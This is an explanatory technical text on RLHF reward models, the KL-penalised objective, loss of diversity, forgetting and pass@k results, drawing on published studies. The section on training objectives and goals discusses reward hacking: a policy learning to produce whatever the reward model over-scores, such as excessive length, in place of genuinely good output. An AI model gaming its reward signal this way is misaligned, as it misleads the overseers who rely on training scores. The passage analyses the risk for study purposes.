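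*Learning to summarize from human feedback* confirmed with far more data that reward models predict human preferences better than ROUGE does. The researchers generated many summaries per post and kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or a reward model. As they increased the number of candidates, human approval peaked sooner and at a much lower level for ROUGE's choices than for the reward model's. ROUGE matched labellers' preferences about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the model trained with human feedback. The reward models still matched labellers' preferences 62% of the time on those better summaries.

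### A language model with one output

Most reward models are language models with a different last layer. In an ordinary language model, the network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and the last layer converts this into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. To build a reward model, researchers remove that layer and put in a linear head, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

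$$r_\phi(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) + b$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at the last token of the response, $w$ and $b$ are the head's parameters, and φ denotes all the reward model's parameters, including those of the network that computes $h$. The head uses the last token because a language model processes text from left to right, so only the last position depends on the whole text. Lambert describes this as the default design. Some newer systems instead have a language model write a verdict or score the response against a written list of criteria.

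The OpenAI summarisation researchers built their reward model by adding a head with random weights to their SFT model. Starting from a pretrained network matters because human data are scarce. In experiments by Böhm and colleagues, a similar scoring network's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.51 when it used BERT, a network pretrained on a large body of text, and 0.35 or lower when it used simpler text encodings. A few thousand ratings are too few for a network to learn what sentences mean, but they can be enough for it to learn which of the features it already represents bear on quality.

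A reward model built this way can detect details that counting words would miss. The OpenAI researchers tested theirs on summaries in which people's roles had been swapped, for instance by changing who left whom. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the original summary higher 97.2% of the time. Labellers also made small edits to improve some summaries. The model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

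### Fitting the scores to comparisons

Preference data don't contain scores, so training needs a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests between pairs. It gives every item a hidden strength and takes the probability that one item beats another to be its share of their combined strength. If each strength is $e^r$, where $r$ is the item's score, the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

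$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the negative log-probability of the choices that people made. For a pair in which they chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

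Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The preference probability is then σ(2.0 − 0.5) = 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20. A gradient step raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one, and the gradient for each score has magnitude 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.70, and the gradient would have had magnitude 0.82 in the opposite direction. Training therefore responds mostly to the pairs that the reward model gets wrong, including pairs that people labelled carelessly.

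If the scores had been 102.0 and 100.5, the probability and the loss would have been the same, because the formula uses only the difference. A score therefore has no natural zero, and a reward of 2.0 doesn't by itself mean that a response is good. The OpenAI researchers set a zero afterwards by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so the loss also doesn't determine how scores on different prompts should relate. This doesn't matter for a policy update that subtracts each prompt's average score.

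The size of the gap between two responses' scores measures how reliably people choose one over the other, which can differ from how much better it is. If 73% of people prefer one response, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. If 95% prefer it, the best gap is about 2.9. Almost everyone will reject a summary with an obvious spelling mistake, while many will miss a subtle factual error. A reward model that fit their choices perfectly would therefore penalise the spelling mistake more heavily.

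A single score also imposes consistency that people may lack. If response A beats B with probability 0.82 and B beats C with probability 0.82, the model implies that A beats C with probability 0.95. If half the labellers like short answers and half like long ones, the best fit gives short and long answers equal scores, which matches neither group's preference.

### In what sense the negative score is a loss

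RLHF solves two optimisation problems in a row. The first fits the reward model's parameters φ to comparisons, and the second fits the policy's parameters θ to the reward model. Leaving out the penalty for drift, they are

$$\hat{\phi} = \arg\min_\phi \; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)\right]$$

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_{\hat{\phi}}(x, y)\right]$$

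In the first problem, training produces the reward model by minimising a loss that someone wrote down as a formula. In the second, the trained reward model replaces that formula. The function −r is a learned loss in the sense that it was learned from data and training the policy minimises its average. Ranzato and colleagues had already defined their loss as the negative expected reward, so the second problem is the same as theirs with a trained network in place of BLEU.

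Cross-entropy loss and a reward model both depend on human data. With cross-entropy, each demonstration affects the loss only on its own prompt, so the loss is undefined for a prompt with no demonstration. A reward model returns a score for any prompt and any response, including responses that nobody wrote or read.

| Criterion | Source of the rule | Needs a human-written answer to the prompt | Scores |
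|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | fixed formula | yes | each token of the supplied answer |
| BLEU or ROUGE as a reward | fixed formula | yes | the whole sampled response |
| Reward model | fitted to judgements | no | the whole sampled response |

Because a reward model can score a response without a written answer for comparison, developers can train the policy on far more prompts than people labelled. But the score is a prediction, and it can be badly wrong for an unfamiliar response. Cross-entropy loss avoids this kind of error because it measures exactly how probable the policy makes a demonstration, although the demonstration itself may be poor.

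The negative score also has no fixed minimum, whereas cross-entropy can't fall below zero, and a value of zero means a perfect prediction. A drop in the negative score from −1 to −3 during training therefore shows that the policy is producing higher-scoring responses, but not how much higher the scores could go.

Developers normally freeze the reward model while the policy trains. If policy training could also adjust the reward model's parameters φ, the easiest way to lower the loss −r would be to make the reward model output larger numbers for everything. Any further change to φ has to come from new human judgements, such as those that Christiano and colleagues gathered throughout training. "Learning to summarize from human feedback" describes collecting judgements in large batches, with the option of another round of comparisons on samples from the latest policy.

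### Discriminators and inverse reinforcement learning

Reward models are closely related to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN trains a generator, which produces samples such as images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell those samples from real ones. The discriminator's output serves as the generator's loss. The gradient can pass through a generated image into the generator, but it can't pass through sampled text, which is also a problem in RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes a system called SeqGAN that gets around this by combining adversarial training with the policy gradient.

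The discriminator's labels are generated automatically, because the training program tracks which samples are real. But they indicate whether a sample is real, which is different from whether it is good. A discriminator trained on human summaries would learn to penalise anything that marks a summary as machine-made, which could include greater clarity. If the generator matched the data perfectly, the best discriminator would give every sample a probability of one half and the learning signal would vanish. A reward model has no such stopping point. When its scores are set so that human-written summaries average 0, a policy's summary can score well above 0.

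Unlike the reward model, the discriminator has to keep learning, because a frozen one would soon receive fakes unlike any it was trained on. As the policy changes, a frozen reward model has the same problem, but developers accept it partly because human comparisons cost money, while real-or-fake labels are free.

Inverse reinforcement learning is older than reward modelling. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour, while the inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in a 2000 paper, starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Both inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling estimate a reward that nobody can write down. Inverse reinforcement learning does so from examples of optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, which for summaries means text written by skilled people. As Böhm and colleagues point out,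 such text is expensive, and the ratings or comparisons of machine output used in reward modelling are cheaper.

Demonstrations also leave more room for error about the reward than comparisons do. An expert's summary shows what the expert chose, but not which alternatives would have been nearly as good and which terrible. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since no other behaviour would have earned more. A comparison between two flawed summaries rules out rewards that order them the wrong way, and the reward model mostly has to score flawed summaries once reinforcement learning begins. Lambert notes that researchers usually treat learning from demonstrations and learning from comparisons as separate fields, despite the shared problem, because the methods differ so much.

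### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Researchers usually grade a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. The policy gradient depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which accuracy ignores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out the consequences using reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses sampled from the policy. Reward variance is low when the responses the policy is likely to produce all get nearly the same score.

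In the French-city example, each answer's logit moves by its probability times the gap between its reward and the policy's average reward. Suppose one reward model orders all four answers correctly but uses most of its −1 to 1 range to separate them from gibberish that the policy never writes. A second model gives 1 to "Paris" and 0 to everything else, so it orders only two of the six pairs correctly.

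| Answer | Probability | True reward | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Lyon | 0.2 | 1 | 1.000 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.986 | 0 |
| Berlin | 0.2 | 0 | 0.980 | 0 |

Adding a tenth of the update to the logits raises the true expected reward by about 0.0001 with the accurate model and by 0.0045 with the inaccurate one, compared with 0.0044 when training on the true reward. The inaccurate model does well only because the single answer it favours is a good one. If it had favoured "Berlin", the policy would have become worse just as quickly.

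Razin and colleagues prove a general version. The time the policy gradient needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. Low variance was already known to make the gradient small, and they show that the gradient also can't grow quickly once training starts, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. They also use a construction much like the table above to prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The second proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate logit for every complete response, which no real language model has.

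Their experiments used Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, and treated an existing high-quality reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixes of data and made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate but had a variance of 0.111, while the variances of the other five ranged from 0.314 to 0.630. Training with the sixth raised the true reward more slowly than training with the less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of those five raised the true reward more than training with the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.256.

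Across the six reward models, the rise in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with variance and accuracy combined. Six models is a small sample, and one of them was built to demonstrate the point. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy won't always correlate negatively with improvement. The experiments are stronger evidence that accuracy isn't enough than they are for any particular formula.

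High variance isn't enough either. In a second set of experiments with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every starting policy. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise more than with the other models. The best reward model also differed from one starting policy to another. This makes sense because the variance depends on which responses the policy tends to write, so a developer can't choose a reward model from a general ranking.

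An obvious fix for low variance is to magnify the scores, but this also magnifies any errors in them, which is harmless only if the reward model is perfect. GRPO does something like this when it divides by the standard deviation of each group, which would restore the accurate model's small gaps in the table above to full size. The main experiments used RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other samples but doesn't divide. Razin and colleagues say their conclusions also hold in practice with GRPO, though one would expect the effect to be weaker there.

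The problem arises only in training. If a developer instead samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### The training objective and the model's goals

The statement "training maximises the expected reward" describes a program that changes parameters, and doesn't imply that the model wants reward. In the usual set-up, the policy doesn't receive the score as an input, and once training ends it can run without the reward model.

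Alex Turner made this point in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded behaviour and that a trained agent needn't come to value reward itself. The comparison with SFT supports him. Nobody supposes that a model trained by cross-entropy wants low cross-entropy, and the previous section showed that the two updates differ only in where the responses come from and how much weight each one gets. A policy that earned high scores for summaries may have developed a tendency to include the main points, a tendency to write at length, or some mixture that has no simple description.

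By this argument, reward-seeking isn't automatic, but it is still possible. One tendency that could earn a high score is working out what the reward model scores highly and producing that. Training would strengthen this tendency like any other that raised the score, and wherever the score differed from true quality, it would earn more than an honest attempt at quality. OpenAI's summarisation work contains a small example of such a difference. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy that followed the reward model's bias towards length would do better in training than one that wrote the best summary. Whether a language model learns to do this deliberately depends on what it can represent about its own training, which needs to be tested experimentally.

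A bad reward can do damage even if the policy doesn't have the goal of maximizing it. The network that Paulus and colleagues trained in 2017 was tiny by current standards and very likely had no concept of ROUGE. It ended its summaries in strings of fragments because updates weighted by ROUGE had made those fragments more probable.

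## What the optimiser is free to change, and the penalty that limits it

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the demonstrations in the proportions in which they occur. Expected reward does not require the text to match the demonstrations, and any change that raises the average score counts as progress. The optimiser, the program that adjusts the parameters, can therefore move the policy to a different response, trade one part of a response against another, and improve the policy beyond the quality of the demonstrations, all of which cross-entropy discourages.

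### Three kinds of freedom

The simplest freedom is the choice of response. Suppose the demonstration for the moon-landing request opens with "A giant rocket ship", while the policy tends to open with "Three astronauts climbed into a rocket" and continues with an equally good explanation. Cross-entropy training lowers the probability of the policy's opening because it differs from the demonstration. If a reward model gives both explanations the same score, training on expected reward does not favour either.

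The reward model scores only the whole response, so training can accept a flaw in one part for a strength in another. Suppose a vivid comparison adds 0.3 to an explanation's score and a wrong date subtracts 0.1. An explanation with both scores 0.2 more than one with neither, so training moves towards it despite the wrong date. Cross-entropy is also summed over tokens, so training may accept a worse fit to one token for a better fit to another, but the target for each token stays the same. Trade-offs within a response can also be useful, because an opening that adds nothing to the score by itself, such as a page of working before an answer, can become more probable if it leads to a better ending.

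A policy trained on a reward can exceed its demonstrations. Suppose that the people answering "Name a large city in France" wrote "Paris" 40% of the time, "Lyon" 30% and "I don't know" 30%. With the rewards used earlier (1 for either French city, 0.3 for "I don't know" and 0 for "Berlin"), a policy that copies those percentages has an expected reward of 0.79, the same as the average of the demonstrations. Training on the reward can raise that to 1. A program could also reach 1 by always choosing the SFT model's most probable answer, "Paris", so imitation doesn't strictly cap quality, but this only works where the most common answer is a good one.

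### With reward alone, any split between Paris and Lyon is optimal

In the French-city example, the expected reward is

$$J = p_{\text{Paris}} + p_{\text{Lyon}} + 0.3\, p_{\text{don't know}}$$

The expected reward reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the probabilities of "Paris" and "Lyon" add up to 1. A policy is therefore optimal if it always answers "Paris", always answers "Lyon", or chooses between the two with equal probability.

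The objective scores these policies equally, but training still moves towards a particular one. The reward update favours "Paris" because it starts out more probable. Following the exact gradient in very small steps until the expected reward reaches 0.99 gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.93 and "Lyon" about 0.05. Their ratio, initially 2.5 to 1, becomes 17 to 1, although both answers earn the same reward.

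*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of narrowing to the expected-reward objective itself. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which cancels the advantage that common answers get from being sampled more often. The policy's probabilities then become proportional to the rewards. In the example, "Paris" and "Lyon" get 43% each, but "I don't know" also gets 13%, which is a drawback. By contrast, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which reinforcement learning explores and ends with a balanced distribution across answers.

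Exact ties are rare with a reward model anyway. If it gave "Lyon" 1.01 instead of 1, always answering "Lyon" would be the only optimal policy, even if the extra 0.01 meant nothing. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the general problem distribution collapse: the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. They stress that better exploration wouldn't help, and that even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal policy would still always produce the same text.

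Korbak and colleagues point out that a full distribution is useful even when a person asking for a summary wants only the best one, though they grant that there is a case for seeking only the best. The distribution shows how certain the model is, and some methods get a better answer by comparing many samples than by taking the single most probable one.

### A charge for moving away from the reference model

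The standard remedy is to subtract a cost that grows as the policy departs from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the frozen SFT model. For one prompt, the objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

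The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence.

Estimating the penalty takes little computation. The program takes a response sampled from the policy, looks up its log-probability under both models, and subtracts β times the difference from the score. If the policy has raised the probability of "Lyon" from 0.2 to 0.4, the difference is log 2, or 0.69, and with β = 0.5 the score of each "Lyon" sample falls by 0.35. If the policy has halved the probability of "Berlin", the score of each "Berlin" sample rises by 0.35. Averaged over the policy's samples, these gains never outweigh the losses.

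The penalty breaks the tie between policies that earn the same reward:

| Policy | Expected reward | KL divergence | Penalised objective, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, unchanged | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Always "Lyon" | 1 | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| Always "Paris" | 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| "Paris" and "Lyon" equally often | 1 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| "Paris" 5/7, "Lyon" 2/7 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

SFT on the single demonstration "Lyon" produces a policy that always answers "Lyon", which does worse on this objective than leaving the reference model unchanged. The best policy with perfect reward gives only full-reward answers, in the same 5 to 2 ratio as the reference model. An even better policy gives up a little reward to stay closer to the reference model.

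### Deriving the best policy

The best policy under the penalised objective has an exact formula, which takes only a few lines to derive. Leave out the prompt to keep the notation short, and write the reward as $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which changes nothing. The reward and the penalty then fit inside one logarithm:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

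The denominator looks like a distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their total, $Z$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the previous line gives

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. Each response's optimal probability is its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, scaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, starts from this formula.

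For the French cities with β = 0.5, the four products are 0.5 × 7.39 = 3.69 for "Paris", 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 for "Lyon", 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for "Berlin" and 0.1 × 1.82 = 0.18 for "I don't know". They add up to 5.55, and dividing each by this total gives the fourth column below.

| Answer | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Lyon | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
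| Berlin | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.00001 |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| Expected reward | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.9999 |

"Paris" stays 2.5 times as probable as "Lyon" in every column. This follows from dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

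When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio is the same as the reference model's. The formula depends only on the difference in rewards, so it doesn't matter that a reward model's scores have no natural zero. With β = 0.5, a meaningless extra 0.01 for "Lyon" now lowers the ratio only from 2.5 to 2.45.

As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the 5-to-2 split, but at exactly zero every split is optimal. In theory, then, even a tiny penalty selects one policy from the many that maximise the reward.

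### How strong the penalty is in practice

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) set the penalty coefficient β to 0.05, following OpenAI's summarisation work. At that value, if one response scores 1 point higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of their original probabilities by $e^{20}$, about 485 million. But a 1-point gap means that only about 73% of people are expected to prefer the higher-scoring response, so the optimal policy would almost never write a summary that about a quarter of people prefer.

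This overstates the effect somewhat, because the reference model's probabilities for long texts also differ by enormous factors. Two 100-token summaries differ by the same factor of 485 million if each token of one is 22% more probable than the matching token of the other. The probabilities from a wordy reference model can therefore outweigh a real difference in quality. But when the reference model finds two responses about equally likely, the reward almost entirely determines their relative probabilities after training.

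Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every response a probability above zero if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that at common settings, such as a low β or equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimum itself concentrates probability on a few responses. Both results are correct. With β = 0.1, "Berlin" keeps a probability of about 0.000013, or one appearance in roughly 77,000 samples. When two correct answers get the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, so the rarer one doesn't catch up. The result from GX-Chen and colleagues matters more in practice, because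 variety is useful only if it appears in samples. They propose changing the target distribution so that it is designed to cover several good answers.

### Reading the optimum as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the strength of new evidence and rescaling. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. The prior odds of "Paris" against "Berlin" are 2.5 to 1. With β = 0.5, the evidence favours "Paris" by a factor of 7.39, so the posterior odds are about 18.5 to 1. Maximising the penalised objective is then variational inference, a standard technique for fitting a convenient distribution to a posterior that is too hard to compute directly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the mathematics was already known from work on control problems.

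On this reading, β determines how many times the evidence is counted. With β = 1, the evidence factor is $e^r$, which is the response's strength in the Bradley–Terry model. Since $e^{r/0.5}$ is $e^r$ squared, setting β to 0.5 counts the same evidence twice, and setting it to 0.05 counts it twenty times. A statistician would object to treating one noisy judgement as twenty independent ones. Developers do it because they want a policy that reliably gives good answers rather than one that faithfully summarises what the raters' votes imply.

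The reading also separates what the policy should do from how to get it there, which Korbak and colleagues consider the more fundamental benefit. The same target distribution can be reached without changing the model, for instance by drawing many samples from the reference model and discarding unacceptable ones. If the results are poor, it then makes sense to ask whether the target was wrong or the method failed to reach it.

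Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework. Their evidence is that reward maximisation without a KL penalty degenerates, while some divergence-minimising methods that aren't reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that the divergence, not the reward, explains the success of RLHF. This seems too strong, because with a constant reward the optimum is just the reference model, so the reward must be responsible for every improvement over it. Several of the experiments below also dropped the penalty and still produced capable models, which weakens the claim that it is essential. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account takes the reward model as given, offers little help in choosing β, and doesn't explain why expected reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

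The formula also describes where training would end if it ran perfectly, but developers usually stop well before that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has drifted a set distance.

### Loss of diversity

Kirk and colleagues measured how RLHF affected the variety of a model's output. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it with PPO against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from the SFT model and 16 from the RLHF model, and compared how much each set varied in wording, meaning and logical content.

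The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and in meaning. The two models barely differed on the logical measure, which measures contradiction between summaries. This may be desirable, since good summaries of the same post shouldn't contradict each other. The RLHF model's summaries of *different* posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests that the model drifted towards a single style.

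Kirk and colleagues also took 16 samples from the SFT model for each post and kept the one with the highest reward. Across different posts, the summaries chosen this way were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's ordinary output. The growing similarity between posts therefore can't come from the reward model alone, and reinforcement learning must have contributed.

When Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty weight β, the summaries of a given post became less varied and performance fell. The formula predicts more variety, because a larger β should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. The trained policies evidently weren't close to the theoretical optimum, so the formula is a poor guide to how a real run will respond to a change in β.

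These 2023 results come from a small model and depend on the task. Early tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference in diversity, though Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, fail on long answers. SFT also changes diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the variety of next-token predictions from the variety of finished texts, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

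Later work has tried to restore diversity by changing the training objective. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes attempts to replace the KL divergence with other measures of distance, which improved diversity but with some loss of alignment with human preferences. Other researchers added a diversity score to the reward when they trained models to write test attacks on other models, and the attacks covered more cases.

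How much the loss of variety matters depends on the use. It matters little to someone who wants one accurate summary, but a lot to a novelist asking for ten plots or for a program that samples a hundred solutions and tests each one.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Because the optimiser is free to choose among good responses, it can pick one that requires little change to the model. This is useful because training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with GRPO on the same prompts, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the best trade-off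 each method offered between learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

As the new task improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly level with GRPO but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest after SFT on mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large drops on the other benchmarks. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem. A small network sees a handwritten digit and has to show whether it is even or odd by naming a digit. If the digit is even, *any* even digit counts as correct. As with "Paris" and "Lyon", many policies are perfect. The SFT labels came from one of these policies, chosen arbitrarily, while reinforcement learning could settle on any of them. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier.

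Forgetting depended almost entirely on how far the network's answers on the *new* task had moved from its original ones, as measured by KL divergence. A single curve relating forgetting to this divergence fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning, and explained 96% of the variation. In the language models, a similar curve explained 71%. Other measures, such as the size of the change in the parameters, were much worse predictors of forgetting.

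The best evidence for this explanation comes from the digit task, where one can calculate which set of perfectly correct labels is closest to the original network's answers. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. So SFT damages old abilities when the demonstrations are far from what the model would have written, rather than inherently.

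Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it lowers the probability of wrong answers. On the chemistry task, a version trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO. An offline method that lowered the probability of wrong answers, but used only examples from other sources, forgot about as much as SFT. The amount of forgetting depended on whether the responses came from the current policy.

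They also prove that the policy gradient converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting point, given a reward of 0 or 1 and some further conditions. In the French-city example, that policy would have the 5-to-2 split, with a KL divergence of 0.36. The exact small-step calculation above instead ended at 17 to 1, with a divergence of 0.48. The proof assumes that each update fully refits the policy to its own successes, which ordinary gradient steps don't do. But 0.48 is still far below the 1.61 of a policy that always answers "Lyon", so the general tendency to stay near the starting point holds even where the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

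The benefit is less clear with a learned reward. When the reward is 0 or 1, the updates shrink to zero once every sample succeeds, and the policy stops changing. A reward model's scores rarely tie, so the policy keeps drifting unless a penalty or early stopping limits the drift.

### Can training reach what the starting model almost never writes?

Staying close to the starting model may also be a limitation. If that model writes a correct proof once in a billion attempts, the optimiser is very unlikely to sample it, even if the proof would be common at the optimum. The optimum multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, which can make an extremely rare response nearly certain when β is small.

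The evidence on this question comes from verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, because "solved" then has a definite meaning. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each sample for a problem is correct with probability $p$, the expected pass@k for that problem is $1 - (1-p)^k$. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 shows how many problems the model can solve when given many attempts.

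Average pass@1 and average pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a starting model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems at small $k$, but their starting models overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k$ = 128. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined.

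The starting models were probably not just guessing, although a wrong argument can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest solved problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The starting model reached the right answer on 25 of them and had at least one valid solution for 24. The trained model also reached the right answer on 25 and had valid solutions for 23. Guessing is even less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

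They also checked how probable the trained model's solutions were under the starting model, and found that the solutions resembled what the starting model already tended to write. They used only two competition problems, so this adds little evidence. Distillation, which is SFT on solutions written by a stronger model, provided a more useful contrast. The distilled model beat its starting model at every $k$ they tested, as one would expect if the demonstrations supplied solutions that the starting model would never have sampled.

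Adding a small KL penalty hardly changed pass@1 but made pass@128 much lower. As with Kirk and colleagues' summaries, the penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near its starting point, did not protect against the loss of variety.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods make a model find its existing solutions more reliably without giving it new ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the claim that the model gains no new solutions. They argue that pass@256 is the wrong test, because ordinary training lowers it regardless of what the model has learned. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 1. More training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it concentrates the policy on fewer solutions, which hurts performance on other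 problems.

To separate gains from losses, one study trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on about 7,500 problems and tracked the test problems it had initially failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but more problems that had been solvable stopped being so. On average over two hard benchmarks, going from 5 passes through the data to 20 raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

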